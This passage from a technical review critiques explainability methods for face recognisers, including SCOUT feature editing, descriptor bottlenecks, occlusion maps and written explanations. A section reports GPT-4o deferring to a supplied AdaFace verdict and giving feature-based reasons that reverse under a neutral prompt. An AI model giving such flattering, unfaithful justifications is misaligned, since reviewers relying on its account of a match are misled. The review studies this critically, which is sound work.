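A feature active in 75% of the bald faces and 3% of the others would have a selectivity of 0.72. SCOUT keeps the ten most selective features and then checks them in the opposite direction, starting from the feature. It takes the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most, with repeated people removed, and calculates what share of them CLIP also considers bald:

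$$A_n(c)=\frac{\text{number of these photographs with a score above 0.5}}{10{,}000}$$

SCOUT discards features whose concept agreement *A<sub>n</sub>* is below 80%, because selectivity alone could favour a feature that is active for bald men but also for many unrelated faces. It also removes repeated people, which prevents the problem with FaceMINT's bindi feature.

The third stage uses the Deep Face Decoder to turn templates back into pictures. In the fourth, Todorov and colleagues add the feature's dictionary vector, scaled to length 1, to a template and restore the template's length:

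$$x'(\alpha)=\frac{x+\alpha\tilde d_n}{\|x+\alpha\tilde d_n\|}$$

The number α is the strength of the edit. They decode the edited and the unedited template and let CLIP score both pictures. The attribute gain is the difference:

$$\Delta_c(\alpha)=s_c(\text{edited picture})-s_c(\text{unedited picture})$$

Comparing two decoded pictures, and not the edited picture with the original photograph, partly cancels out whatever the decoder adds to every face. The scores come from new phrases, five for the concept and five against it. Todorov and colleagues calculated the gain for all 100 ways of choosing three from each group, and averaged the results over 100 people from LFW. The results for "bald" were these, according to Todorov and colleagues:

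| Recogniser | Feature | Selectivity | Concept agreement | Gain at strength 0.2 | Gain at strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 5971 | 0.719 | 99.9% | 0.200 | 0.527 |
| ArcFace | 915 | 0.572 | 99.9% | 0.197 | 0.495 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 4430 | 0.794 | 100.0% | 0.107 | 0.487 |
| Swin transformer | 5713 | 0.593 | 92.3% | 0.042 | 0.283 |

A gain of 0.527 could mean that CLIP's confidence that a face is bald rises from 0.10 to 0.63. All four features raised CLIP's confidence that the decoded faces were bald, though by very different amounts. At strength 0.4, the one face that Todorov and colleagues use as an illustration has a larger gain than average for every recogniser, especially the Swin transformer, where its gain is 0.734 compared with an average of 0.283.

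### Words outside the usual lists

SCOUT also accepts phrases outside standard attribute lists. It found features for "long red hair" in the Swin transformer, "singing" and "forehead dot" in the two AdaFace models, and "animated faces" in ArcFace. The features' selectivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and their concept agreement from 81% to 90%. Unlike the attributes in CLIP-SMU's experiments, these concepts did not come from a labelled collection.

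FaceMINT's examiners had already found close counterparts for several of them by hand, including the bindi and the caricatures. This supports both methods, since people and CLIP came to similar names. The comparison also shows that a feature can have more than one plausible name. When people described the pictures for "mouth obstructed", some mentioned an instrument or a microphone near the face. SCOUT's "singing" feature might likewise respond to a microphone in front of the mouth. Testing that feature with the phrase "a microphone near the mouth", and then with photographs of people singing without a microphone, would help decide between the two names.

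The search checks whether any feature fits a phrase that a user thought of. It does not label each of the 8,192 features, so a feature that nobody has a phrase for stays unnamed. Todorov and colleagues don't report how many phrases they tried, or for how many the search found nothing, so we can't estimate from the successful examples how much of the dictionary people can put into words.

A word may also correspond to several features. The feature chosen for "sunglasses" in ArcFace had a selectivity of 0.356. The average feature is active in 0.4% of templates (32 out of 8,192), so this one was probably active in few faces without sunglasses. If so, it was inactive in well over half of the 1,024 faces with the clearest sunglasses. Other features may be active in those faces, perhaps depending on the type of glasses or who wears them.

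Concept agreement is hard to judge without knowing how common the attribute is. The feature for "smiling" had a selectivity of only 0.249 and an agreement of 83.9%. If CLIP labeled 60% of all the photographs as smiling, a feature unrelated to smiles would have an agreement of about 60%. Similar agreement for a rare attribute, such as a forehead dot, would be much stronger evidence, provided that CLIP does not give high scores to ordinary foreheads. Todorov and colleagues do not report how common each attribute is across all the photographs.

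### How much of a template the dictionary covers

SCOUT's reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.77 to 0.83 with the original templates, depending on the recogniser. The squared cosine is the share of a template's squared length that lies along the reconstruction, so the reconstructions miss about 31% to 41% of the squared length. Todorov and colleagues call the reconstruction error low, at 0.0006 to 0.0008. These figures match the cosines only if they are averages over the template's 512 entries. For a template with a squared length of 1, an error of 0.0008 per entry adds up to about 0.4.

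FaceMINT's comparable autoencoders reached cosines of 0.9998 for AdaFace and 1.0000 for SwinFace, but they used 400 or 200 active features from a dictionary of 65,536. In Rot and colleagues' own tests, the error depended heavily on the number of active features. For AdaFace, it was 0.22 with 50 active features, 0.10 with 200 and 0.0003 with 400, compared with about 0.9 when nearly all features were left out. Any description of a template that is short enough to read is therefore incomplete.

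The missing part does little harm to editing, because SCOUT adds the dictionary vector to the original template, not to the reconstruction, so everything the dictionary fails to capture stays in place. The missing part matters more for explanation. Even if all 32 active features were named correctly, the list would leave out about a third of the template, and that third could contain information that a match depends on.

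Todorov and colleagues also describe the features as diverse and non-redundant, because the average cosine between two dictionary vectors is only 0.045 to 0.058, slightly above the 0.035 expected for random directions. But duplicates would barely change this average, because 8,192 features form over 33 million pairs. If every feature had ten near-copies, the average would rise by about 0.001.

### Is the edited face really balder?

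The decoder that produces the edited pictures might add a convincing attribute that the template direction does not represent. Todorov and colleagues therefore decoded the same edited ArcFace templates with a second decoder, Arc2Face, which other researchers trained independently. Arc2Face is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The gains went in the same direction with both decoders for all four concepts compared, "smiling", "overweight", "gray beard" and "sunglasses", so a quirk of one decoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gains did differ in size. For one smiling face at strength 0.2, the gain was 0.32 with one decoder and 0.94 with the other.

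With both decoders, the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14, selected the photographs, checked the features and graded the decoded pictures. Grading with new phrases protects against a feature that fits only the exact wording of the search, but not against a mistake that CLIP makes with every wording. If CLIP tended to rate high foreheads as bald, the search would pick a feature for high foreheads, the decoder would draw high foreheads, and CLIP would again rate the faces as balder. Rot and colleagues had more varied checks for their hand-named features, including separate classifiers for age and ethnicity as well as the 89 people, though they too used CLIP where they had no suitable classifier. Asking people to compare SCOUT's edited and unedited faces would be an inexpensive test.

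A second gap is that Todorov and colleagues do not report the attribute gain for random directions or for features unrelated to the concept. They tried every direction in the dictionary, but measured only how the edits affected matching. A control is needed because the edits are large. If 32 nearly perpendicular features together make up a reconstruction of length 0.77, each contributes about 0.14 on average, so an edit of strength 0.4 adds roughly three times the usual amount. The edited template may lie outside the region on which the decoder was trained. If the decoder then draws smoother faces with less distinct hair, CLIP's score for "bald" could rise whatever the direction of the edit. Measuring the gain from edits of the same strength along 100 random directions would show how much of the 0.527 is specific to feature 5971.

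A random direction would probably do worse, given how well the feature picked out bald faces in real photographs. But that result wouldn't show whether the feature changes baldness alone. Baldness correlates with being male and older, and the corresponding feature in FaceMINT had to be named "bald white men". SCOUT's gain measures only the requested concept, so an edit that also made every face older and more masculine could score the same as one that removed only the hair. Measuring the gains for "old", "male" and "eyeglasses" after the same edit would distinguish these cases.

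### Why the edited templates stay similar

Todorov and colleagues also measure the cosine between the edited and the original template, and treat high values as a sign that the edit preserves identity. These values follow almost entirely from the strength of the edit. Suppose that the direction is at right angles to the template. Both have length 1, so by Pythagoras the sum has length √(1 + α²), and the part of it along the original template is still 1. The cosine is therefore

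$$\cos(x',x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The formula contains nothing about the face, the recogniser or the concept, yet it reproduces the similarities that Todorov and colleagues give for their example faces:

| Strength α | Formula | Reported similarity | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.995 | Smiling |
| 0.15 | 0.989 | 0.989 | Sunglasses |
| 0.20 | 0.981 | 0.980 to 0.981 | Bald, smiling, overweight |
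| 0.30 | 0.958 | 0.957 | Sunglasses |
| 0.40 | 0.928 | 0.925 to 0.930 | Bald, overweight, gray beard |
| 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.860 | Gray beard |

The agreement is unsurprising, because almost any direction in 512 dimensions is nearly at right angles to a given template. A similarity of 0.93 would have appeared for "bald", "singing" or a direction with no meaning. For strengths α below 1, even the direction that lowers the similarity most can only reduce it to √(1 − α²), which is 0.917 at strength 0.4.

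This affects the comparison with image editing. StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter change the picture of a face, after which the recogniser computes a new template from the edited picture. Todorov and colleagues applied all three methods to photographs from CelebA-HQ, with 100 for each attribute, and pooled the results from the four recognisers. The table gives the largest gain that each method reached for a sufficient share of the faces, followed by the template similarity at that gain:

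| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT achieves similar gains for three of the concepts with much less change to the template. This helps anyone who wants to produce variants of a stored template that still belong to the same person, and SCOUT needs no edited photograph. Todorov and colleagues compared the other methods' edited pictures with an unedited picture from the same image generator, so the loss from recreating the face does not count against those methods.

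The higher similarity is not clearly better for someone who wants to know how the recogniser treats baldness. They need the edited template to match the one that the recogniser would compute if the same person lost their hair. SCOUT's experiments cannot test this because they never feed a picture back into the recogniser. The photo edits in FaceMINT suggest that the real change may be larger. Adding hair to bald men moved their templates to a similarity of 0.75, while SCOUT's strongest edits for "bald" stayed at 0.91. The recognisers and photographs differ, and careless photo editing also lowers the similarity, but part of SCOUT's advantage could come from making only a fraction of the change that baldness would cause.

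### Edited templates still match, whatever the direction

Todorov and colleagues tested matching directly with a much stronger edit, α = 1, which reduces a template's similarity to its original to about 0.71. They edited one template in each same-person pair from LFW and left the other alone. The threshold stayed where it gave a false match rate of 1% for unedited templates. They repeated this for all 8,192 directions of each recogniser and recorded the false non-match rate:

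| Recogniser | Unedited | Average direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Swin transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The percentages are consistent with LFW's standard test, which has 3,000 same-person pairs. If that test was used, the recognisers rejected six to ten pairs before the edits and 19 to 22 after edits in the worst direction. This is a success for editing, since a user can add any feature at full strength and the template will almost always still match the right person.

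The test is also easy to pass. Leroy and colleagues measured an average ArcFace match score of about 0.71 between two LFW photographs of the same person. An edit at right angles to both templates divides the score by √2, which leaves 0.50. Rot and colleagues use recognition thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so a typical pair would still score far above the threshold. NIST's stricter false match rate of one in 10,000 would require a higher threshold and reduce that margin.

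None of this is evidence that baldness, or any other named feature, drives the recogniser's decisions. If changing a feature hardly ever changes a decision, the natural conclusion is that the feature matters little for these pairs. Even that would go too far as a general statement, because same-person pairs with high scores can absorb large changes. To see where a feature could matter, let *y* be the template of the other face, also of length 1. The match score after the edit is

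$$\cos(x',y)=\frac{x\cdot y+\alpha\,\tilde d_n\cdot y}{\|x+\alpha\tilde d_n\|}$$

The denominator is nearly the same for every direction, so a feature's effect on the score depends mostly on the product of its direction with *y*, which is larger if the other face also has the feature. Suppose that two different people score 0.30 and an edit of strength 0.4 adds baldness to one. The score rises to 0.37 if the other person is bald and the product is 0.25, but falls to 0.28 if the product is 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the edit would cause a false match in the first case and a correct rejection in the second.

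These numbers are invented, and Todorov and colleagues did not measure the real ones. They report false non-matches after editing but not false matches, and they average over same-person pairs without separating those that share a feature from those that don't.

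## Can words explain why two particular faces were matched?

A match score compares two photographs, so an explanation of it has to refer to both. SCOUT names a feature of one template, which is not enough. A score may rise because both faces have beards, but it may also rise because both lack some feature. In the earlier example of a direction that records glasses, the score rises as much for two faces without glasses as for two faces with them.

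Researchers have tried three ways to explain a single comparison. Some build a recogniser that must compute its score from named descriptions, some hide parts of the two faces and measure how the score changes, and others ask a generative vision-language model, which writes free text about images.

### A recogniser built from descriptions

Forensic examiners often compare faces using a checklist from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) that divides the face into 19 components and lists descriptors for each. Yalavarthi and Ratha (2024), in *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability*, built a recogniser around 120 of these descriptors. It is a concept bottleneck model, meaning that one layer consists of scores for named concepts and the model has to compute its output from those scores.

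The recogniser works in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into a vector. A small added network adjusts this vector, and the model blends the adjusted and original versions.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each descriptor into a vector. The cosine between the image vector and each text vector gives 120 scores.
3. A softmax within each component turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so the descriptors for the nose, for example, compete with each other.
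4. A learned table of numbers, the aggregation matrix, turns the 120 shares into a template.

If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of descriptor *n* and *w<sub>n</sub>* is its row in the aggregation matrix, the template is

$$t=\sum_{n=1}^{120}p_n w_n$$

The model compares two templates by cosine similarity, as usual. Yalavarthi and Ratha trained it on 500,000 photographs with AdaFace's loss, adjusting the matrix, the added network and the last part of the image encoder. No face dataset has labels for these descriptors, so they used only identity labels.

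They tested it on five collections of face pairs, with these accuracies:

| Collection | Main difficulty | Descriptor model | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Everyday variation | 98.38% | 99.82% |
| CFP-FP | Frontal against profile views | 90.88% | 98.49% |
| CALFW | Age differences | 89.36% | 96.08% |
| AgeDB | Age differences | 81.18% | 98.05% |
| CPLFW | Pose differences | 87.71% | 93.13% |
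| Average | | 89.50% | 97.11% |

In the table, the descriptor model makes 3.6 times as many errors as AdaFace on average, and nearly ten times as many on AgeDB. These results do not support Yalavarthi and Ratha's conclusion that the explanations come without a significant loss of performance. The descriptor model is also a new recogniser, so its explanations apply to its own decisions and not to AdaFace's.

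### Shared descriptors and their weights

The model explains a match by listing descriptors that score highly for both faces, and a non-match by listing the components where the two faces differ most. Yalavarthi and Ratha show examples of these lists but do not measure their quality for faces. They also built a version for chest X-rays and compared its output with radiologists' reports. Text overlap was 0.31 on one measure and 0.27 on another, where 1 is the best score.

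The lists leave out part of the calculation. If the second face has shares *q<sub>n</sub>* and template *t′*, the match score is

$$\text{match score}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,q_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)}{\|t\|\,\|t'\|}$$

A shared descriptor's contribution therefore depends on its row in the matrix as well as its shares. Suppose that "bulbous nasal tip" has a share of 0.9 in both faces and that the product of its row with itself is 0.04. It adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.04, or about 0.03, to the numerator. If "arched eyebrows" has a share of 0.6 in both faces and the product of its row with itself is 2, it adds 0.72. A list ordered by shares puts the nasal tip first, although the eyebrows contribute about 22 times as much.

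Because the model is built this way, anyone with access to it could calculate all 14,400 terms of the numerator exactly. This is an advantage over explanations of ordinary recognisers, as it would show how much each score mattered, provided that the scores measure what their names describe.

### Concept leakage

A score can carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call concept leakage. The score for "bulbous nasal tip" is a decimal number, and during training the model can learn to use small variations in it to encode anything that helps tell people apart, such as skin tone or hairstyle. The model would still compute every match from named scores, but the names would be misleading.

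Several features of the descriptor model make leakage likely. The loss rewards correct identities but has no term for correct descriptors. Identity training also changes the image vectors used to compute the scores. Even before training, the 120 text vectors define 120 directions in CLIP's space, and an image vector's positions along that many directions reveal a great deal about the image, whatever the directions are called.

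The softmax step may add to the problem. Yalavarthi and Ratha mention no temperature, and CLIP's cosines differ only slightly. Three descriptors with cosines of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would get shares of 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327, so people's entries in the matrix would differ only in the second or third decimal place. If the cosines were first multiplied by 100, the shares would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, much closer to a selection of one descriptor.

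To check whether CLIP still connected words and pictures after training, Yalavarthi and Ratha had it sort the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories such as cats, ships and aeroplanes:

| Version | Face recognition | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 74.11% | 96.91% |
| Whole image encoder trained | 94.80% | 12.59% |
| Final descriptor model | 89.50% | 94.27% |

Training the whole image encoder gave the best recognition but reduced sorting accuracy almost to the chance level of 10%. Yalavarthi and Ratha rejected this version because its words no longer meant anything. Their description doesn't say whether it also computed its templates from the 120 scores. If it did, this is a clear case of leakage, because the scores identify people well without measuring what their words describe.

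The final model passed the CIFAR-10 test, but that is weak evidence that it can judge the shape of a nose, because CIFAR-10 tests broad categories such as cats and ships. The model's face recognition improved by 15 percentage points during training. Either the scores became more accurate about the descriptors or they started to carry other information about identity, and the experiments do not show which.

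Two further tests could show whether the words explain a match. One would keep only the top descriptor for each component and discard the decimals. If accuracy collapsed, the matches had depended on information missing from the list of descriptors. The other would replace the 120 descriptors with phrases about furniture and retrain the model. If it recognised faces equally well, the facial vocabulary would have contributed little to the result.

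### Hiding the same part of both faces

Researchers can study an existing recogniser without changing it by altering the photographs instead. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche, 2022) systematically covered parts of the images and mapped how the distance between the templates changed. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to named parts of the face.

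Their software finds landmarks on each face and uses them to divide each picture into 13 areas, including the eyes, cheeks and background. It covers the same area in both photographs, computes new templates and subtracts the new match score from the old one. If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.52 when the noses are hidden, the noses contributed 0.08 to the similarity. If the score rises, the hidden area was making the faces less similar.

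Hiding one area at a time can miss information that several areas share. Suppose that hiding either eye lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.58, but hiding both lowers it to 0.40. Neither eye seems important when tested separately. Doh and colleagues therefore also use a greedy procedure, which hides the area that lowers the score most, keeps it hidden, and then finds the next area. It stops when the changes become small or after a set number of steps. A second run finds the areas that raise the score most when hidden. The final map averages the results of the one-at-a-time and greedy procedures.

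Large areas tend to have larger effects simply because they cover more of the picture. To correct for this, Doh and colleagues weight each change by the inverse of the area's size in the first photograph and again by the inverse of its size in the second:

$$C_n=\Delta S_n\cdot\frac{w_{A,n}\,w_{B,n}}{\sum_i w_{A,i}\,w_{B,i}},\qquad w_{A,n}=\frac{\text{size of picture }A}{\text{size of area }n\text{ in }A}$$

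This probably overcorrects, because it divides by the size twice. If an eye covers 2% of each picture and a cheek covers 10%, the eye gets 25 times the weight of the cheek. A drop of 0.01 from hiding the eye then counts for more than a drop of 0.20 from hiding the cheek. Anyone reading the map should also look at the unweighted changes.

### What the hidden areas revealed

Doh and colleagues applied the method to two versions of FaceNet, trained on different collections. To choose which areas to display, they first used 200 CelebA photographs to estimate how strongly each area affected the template's 512 entries. The area ranked highest for both versions is abbreviated "B", evidently the background. The software has no separate areas for hair and ears, so some of this effect may come from them. However, the rankings measure changes to templates, not to match scores.

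In the example comparisons, some areas counted as dissimilar even when both photographs showed the same person, and some counted as similar when the photographs showed different people. To test the maps, Doh and colleagues copied a patch from one face onto the other. The match score rose, and the copied area usually changed from dissimilar to similar. But untouched areas changed too, including an eye in one example and a cheek in another.

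Doh and colleagues suggest that the recogniser processes the face as a whole, so a new nose can change the effect of an eye. They also note that the rectangular patches sometimes overlapped neighbouring areas. Some of the change could come from the display, because the method divides each positive contribution by the sum of all positive contributions. A larger contribution from one area therefore makes the others look smaller. This can change the strength of a colour on the map, but it can't turn an area from similar to dissimilar.

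Changing the input and measuring the score gives direct evidence about a particular match, which neither CLIP-SMU nor the alignment map provides. However, the resulting words only name parts of the face, such as the nose, so like a heat map they don't show which property of that part was responsible.

### The recogniser never trained on masked faces

Covering the nose with a black polygon removes information, but it also makes the photograph unlike ordinary training photographs, so the polygon itself may change the template. Covering both photographs also gives them a shared feature. If losing the noses lowers the score by 0.10 and sharing a black polygon raises it by 0.06, the measured contribution of the nose is only 0.04.

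Doh and colleagues compared black, white and random-noise masks. Black and white masks gave similar maps, and noise masks gave modestly different ones, so the mask's colour is unlikely to cause large errors. All three masks have the same shape, however, so their shape could still affect the results. Križaj and colleagues found earlier that their decoders drew glasses when a plain block covered the eyes. For some recognisers, covering both pairs of eyes may therefore resemble putting glasses on both people.

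A more natural test would replace the nose with another realistic nose, as Plesh and colleagues did when they searched for directions in template space. Averaging the score over many replacement noses would measure the effect of this person's nose compared with a typical one. Each replacement has to match the lighting and pose, or the edit itself will affect the score.

The method also works best when both faces are frontal and in nearly the same pose, and Doh and colleagues recommend it for such pairs. If one face is frontal and the other is in profile, the two masks cover different shapes and different parts of the face. The researchers did not test whether people understand the maps or make better decisions with them.

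### Translating only the features that affected a decision

TEXTER, a method from Yamauchi and colleagues, uses words for properties as well as places. For a picture of a cat, they obtained "whisker spots" with it instead of "cushions". So far, they have shown it on classifiers of ordinary objects.

To find the units that contributed most to a prediction, TEXTER sets all the units in a layer to zero and raises them to their real values in 100 steps. At each step it calculates how strongly each unit affects the score for the predicted category, and it selects the six units with the largest totals. It then generates a picture, called the concept image, that strongly activates these units. It translates this image into CLIP's space and compares the result with about 130 candidate phrases written by a language model and a vision-language model.

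For a convolutional network (ResNet-50), the classifier assigned 92% of the concept images to the category it had predicted for the original photograph. The figure was only 11% for a vision transformer, probably because each unit mixes several features. It rose to 99% when Yamauchi and colleagues first separated the features with a sparse autoencoder.

The main test of the phrases is partly circular, because Yamauchi and colleagues grade phrases by how well they fit the concept image, which is also how TEXTER chooses them. With ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, compared with 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random. Yamauchi and colleagues also run a test that removes or inserts the image regions a phrase refers to, which depends less on the concept images.

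A version for face pairs could hold the second template fixed and calculate how each unit in the first affects the match score. If the units were the entries of the template, the average template of many faces would be a better starting point than zero, because the contributions would then add up to the difference between this person's match score and that of an average face. Starting from zero would not work because the match score does not depend on a template's length. Scaling a template up from near zero would not change the score, so the contributions would add up to zero.

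The phrases would also have to describe a relation between two faces, such as "both have heavy eyebrows" or "only one has a beard". The method would need to include features that both faces lack, since these can raise the score too. Researchers could then test a phrase by changing the named feature in one photograph and checking whether the score moved by roughly the predicted amount.

### Training a model to write explanations

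Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, trained a model to compare two faces and explain its verdict in writing. A face recognition network encodes each photograph as a template. Further layers convert the two templates, separated by a marker, into a form that a language model can use. GPT-2, an older and relatively small language model, then writes the text.

The training data consist of 79,771 pairs from VGGFace2, of which 7,689 show the same person. Nobody had recorded the reasons for any match, so Hannan and colleagues generated them with the vision-language model Llama 3.2. The model described each face separately, then wrote an explanation based on both descriptions and whether the pair matched. There are two sets of explanations, averaging 53 and 122 words. Hannan and colleagues state that human annotators verified the texts, but they give no procedure or results.

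VerLM therefore learned from text whose writer already knew the answer and could not see a recogniser's calculations. Its training rewards text that sounds like a reason for the verdict, whether or not that text names the features that affected the templates or their similarity.

The grading has the same limitation. Hannan and colleagues compared VerLM's output with Llama's texts using METEOR and BLEU, which measure shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meanings with a language model. On the shorter texts, VerLM scored 0.399, 0.156 and 0.904, compared with 0.334, 0.105 and 0.888 for a simpler model without the layers that combine the two faces. VerLM imitates Llama's explanations better, but the results do not include how often its verdict was correct. Accuracy alone could be misleading, because always answering "different people" would be right for about 90% of the pairs.

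One of VerLM's sample explanations sounds reasonable but is inconsistent. It describes both people as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline, then lists hair colour and facial structure among the differences that suggest they are two individuals.

The final stage of training also changes the face encoder, so the finished model does not describe the original recogniser. Hannan and colleagues also tested a version with a frozen encoder. Its METEOR score was 0.367 on the shorter texts and 0.352 on the longer ones, where the full model scored 0.355. That version would be a better basis for describing an existing recogniser, though it would still need training texts based on what affects the match score. Hannan and colleagues leave tests of whether the explanations are faithful, and whether they help people, to future work.

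### The same faces explained in opposite ways

A general vision-language model can write about a pair of faces without special training. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) gave 200 pairs from LFW to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose 50 for each kind of AdaFace decision: false non-matches, false matches, correct non-matches and correct matches.

They used three prompts. The first gave AdaFace's match score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain why the verdict was right. The second attributed the score to "a face recognition model" and asked for an explanation. The third mentioned neither a model nor a score, and asked whether the two images showed the same person and why. The number of correct verdicts depended heavily on the prompt:

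| AdaFace's decision | AdaFace's score and verdict given | Score from an unnamed model given | No score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Sony and colleagues call these figures the accuracy of the explanations, but the figures count verdicts, and the paper does not describe people systematically grading the reasons. On AdaFace's 100 errors, GPT-4o agreed with AdaFace's verdict 84 times when given the first prompt and disagreed every time when given the neutral one.

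The reasons changed along with the verdicts. For one false match, GPT-4o answered the first prompt by attributing AdaFace's decision to the alignment of eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. Given the neutral prompt, it cited differences in eye spacing and nose width as evidence of two different people. AdaFace's calculation was the same in both cases. GPT-4o received the photographs and, for two of the prompts, the score. It had no access to AdaFace's templates or network, so its statements about how AdaFace reached the decision were guesses.

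In other false matches, the text listed clear differences between the faces but still ended with AdaFace's decision that they matched. A reader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed this useful evidence.

A text can also describe the faces accurately but give the wrong cause for an error. Some of AdaFace's mistakes happened because the face detector had cropped the picture badly or selected another person, so an accurate comparison of the two intended faces would not explain them.

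The neutral prompt gives the best answer to whether two photographs show the same person. But if AdaFace matches two faces and GPT-4o's text explains why the people are different, the text cannot be AdaFace's reason for the match. The text is GPT-4o's separate judgment, even when the two models agree and this is less obvious. A newer, more accurate model would have the same limitation as long as it received only the photographs and the score.

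The review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) says language explanations should be both closely tied to visual evidence and faithful. GPT-4o's answers to the neutral prompt show that these are separate requirements, because a text can describe the photographs well without giving any information about the recogniser.

### Several models giving reasons

In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether several vision-language models do better together. They used 200,000 pairs from LFW, half of them showing the same person, and four open-weight models (Gemma 4, InternVL3, Ovis 2.6 and Qwen3-VL). They prompted the models for a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a justification, recommending that they look at features such as the eyes, nose and jawline and ignore clothing and background.

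In the second stage, a third model produced a final score from the results of two others. Estrada-Real and colleagues varied whether the third model also received the photographs and the written justifications. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Gemma alone had an EER of 1.30%. The best combination with photographs and scores reached 1.08%, and adding the justifications improved accuracy only slightly, lowering the EER to 1.06%.

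The combined system performed much worse at a strict threshold. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, which NIST requires for online services, the combination with the best EER rejected 30.5% of same-person pairs, compared with 21.4% for Gemma alone. The models usually gave scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely.

Estrada-Real and colleagues report that the combined models beat dedicated recognisers overall, but their version of AdaFace seems to have performed unusually badly. It rejected 6.1% of same-person pairs at the strict threshold, while Sony and colleagues measured 0.9% on tightly cropped LFW photographs. The two studies used different pairs, but the rejection rate in the newer study hardly changed when the threshold was relaxed tenfold. This suggests that a fixed share of the pairs failed for a reason unrelated to the threshold, such as the detector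 selecting the wrong face in a group photograph.

To assess the explanations, Estrada-Real and colleagues chose a correct decision close to the threshold and the most confident errors of each model. They checked by hand whether each text referred to visible features, was specific, compared the two faces, expressed suitable uncertainty and avoided invented details. They did not turn these judgements into scores, because there is no reference list of the right reasons for a match.

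In one case, Gemma gave two different people a similarity score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the explanation specific, grounded in the photographs and consistent with the score. An explanation of a wrong decision can meet these criteria because they test whether the text fits the photographs and the score, not whether the named features led to the score.

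In the sample response, the score comes before the justification, which is a further reason for doubt. These models write one piece of text at a time, each based on what came before, so the justification could not have influenced the score. It may still describe features that affected the score, but the test provides no evidence of this.

Giving a vision-language model the recogniser's output does not solve the problem either. Estrada-Real and colleagues summarise another 2026 study, by Sony, Jain and Ross, in which a recogniser's scores and decisions made such models more accurate. But their explanations still referred to facial features that were unverifiable or invented.

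### When a second opinion is useful

A person reviewing a possible match needs to know whether it is right, but may not need to know how the recogniser reached its decision. Another model can help if it makes different mistakes. Sony and colleagues found evidence of this when they combined AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP-2, a general image-text model. On IJB-B, a collection of difficult photographs, the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of one in a million rose from 72.6% to 83.3%. BLIP-2 was much less accurate than AdaFace on its own, so it must have used information that AdaFace missed. Because of this difference, BLIP-2 is useful for checking AdaFace's matches but poor at explaining how AdaFace reached them.

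Written reasons can also reveal mistakes that a score alone does not. In one test by Estrada-Real and colleagues, the second photograph contained several people, and Gemma's text showed that the other models had compared the wrong ones. In another, Ovis's answer contradicted two low scores because the model had compared two people within the same photograph, an error that was easy to find from its text.

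The evidence for better matching decisions is mixed. Sony and colleagues selected 4,000 pairs from IJB-S, a surveillance collection, because they were difficult for AdaFace. GPT-4o was right on 74.5% of them and AdaFace on 42.0%. This selection put AdaFace at a disadvantage, since it had wrongly accepted all 2,000 of the different-person pairs. GPT-4o declined to score 221 pairs, which count as errors in its 74.5%. On a broader set of 4,489 same-person pairs and 20,000 randomly chosen different-person pairs, combining the two models' scores brought no improvement.

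Even an accurate second model may add little, partly because it raises false alarms. Suppose a recogniser makes one error in 1,000 comparisons and the second model is wrong in 1.3% of cases. Even if the second model catches the error, it will also flag about 13 correct decisions, so a reviewer would have to check about 14 cases to find one mistake. That may be worthwhile before an arrest, but not each time someone unlocks a phone.

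The prompt also affected GPT-4o's answers in the LFW test. GPT-4o identified all 100 of AdaFace's errors when the prompt omitted AdaFace's score, but only 16 when it included the score and verdict. A reviewer who wants an independent check should therefore ask for it before adding the recogniser's result to the prompt, and should treat the answer as another assessment of the photographs.

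## How reliable is CLIP as a translator of faces?

The alignment map and SCOUT both take their words from CLIP, and SCOUT also uses CLIP to grade its edited faces. If CLIP's vector for a phrase does not match what people mean by it, the description of the recogniser will also be wrong, and checking it with CLIP won't reveal the mistake.

### Why a cosine has no natural zero

A photograph might have a cosine of 0.24 with "eyeglasses" and 0.23 with "no eyeglasses". To see why this is weak evidence of glasses, let *v* be the image vector and *t* the text vector, both of length 1. Let v̄ and t̄ be the averages over a collection of photographs and a list of phrases. The cosine is then a sum of four parts:

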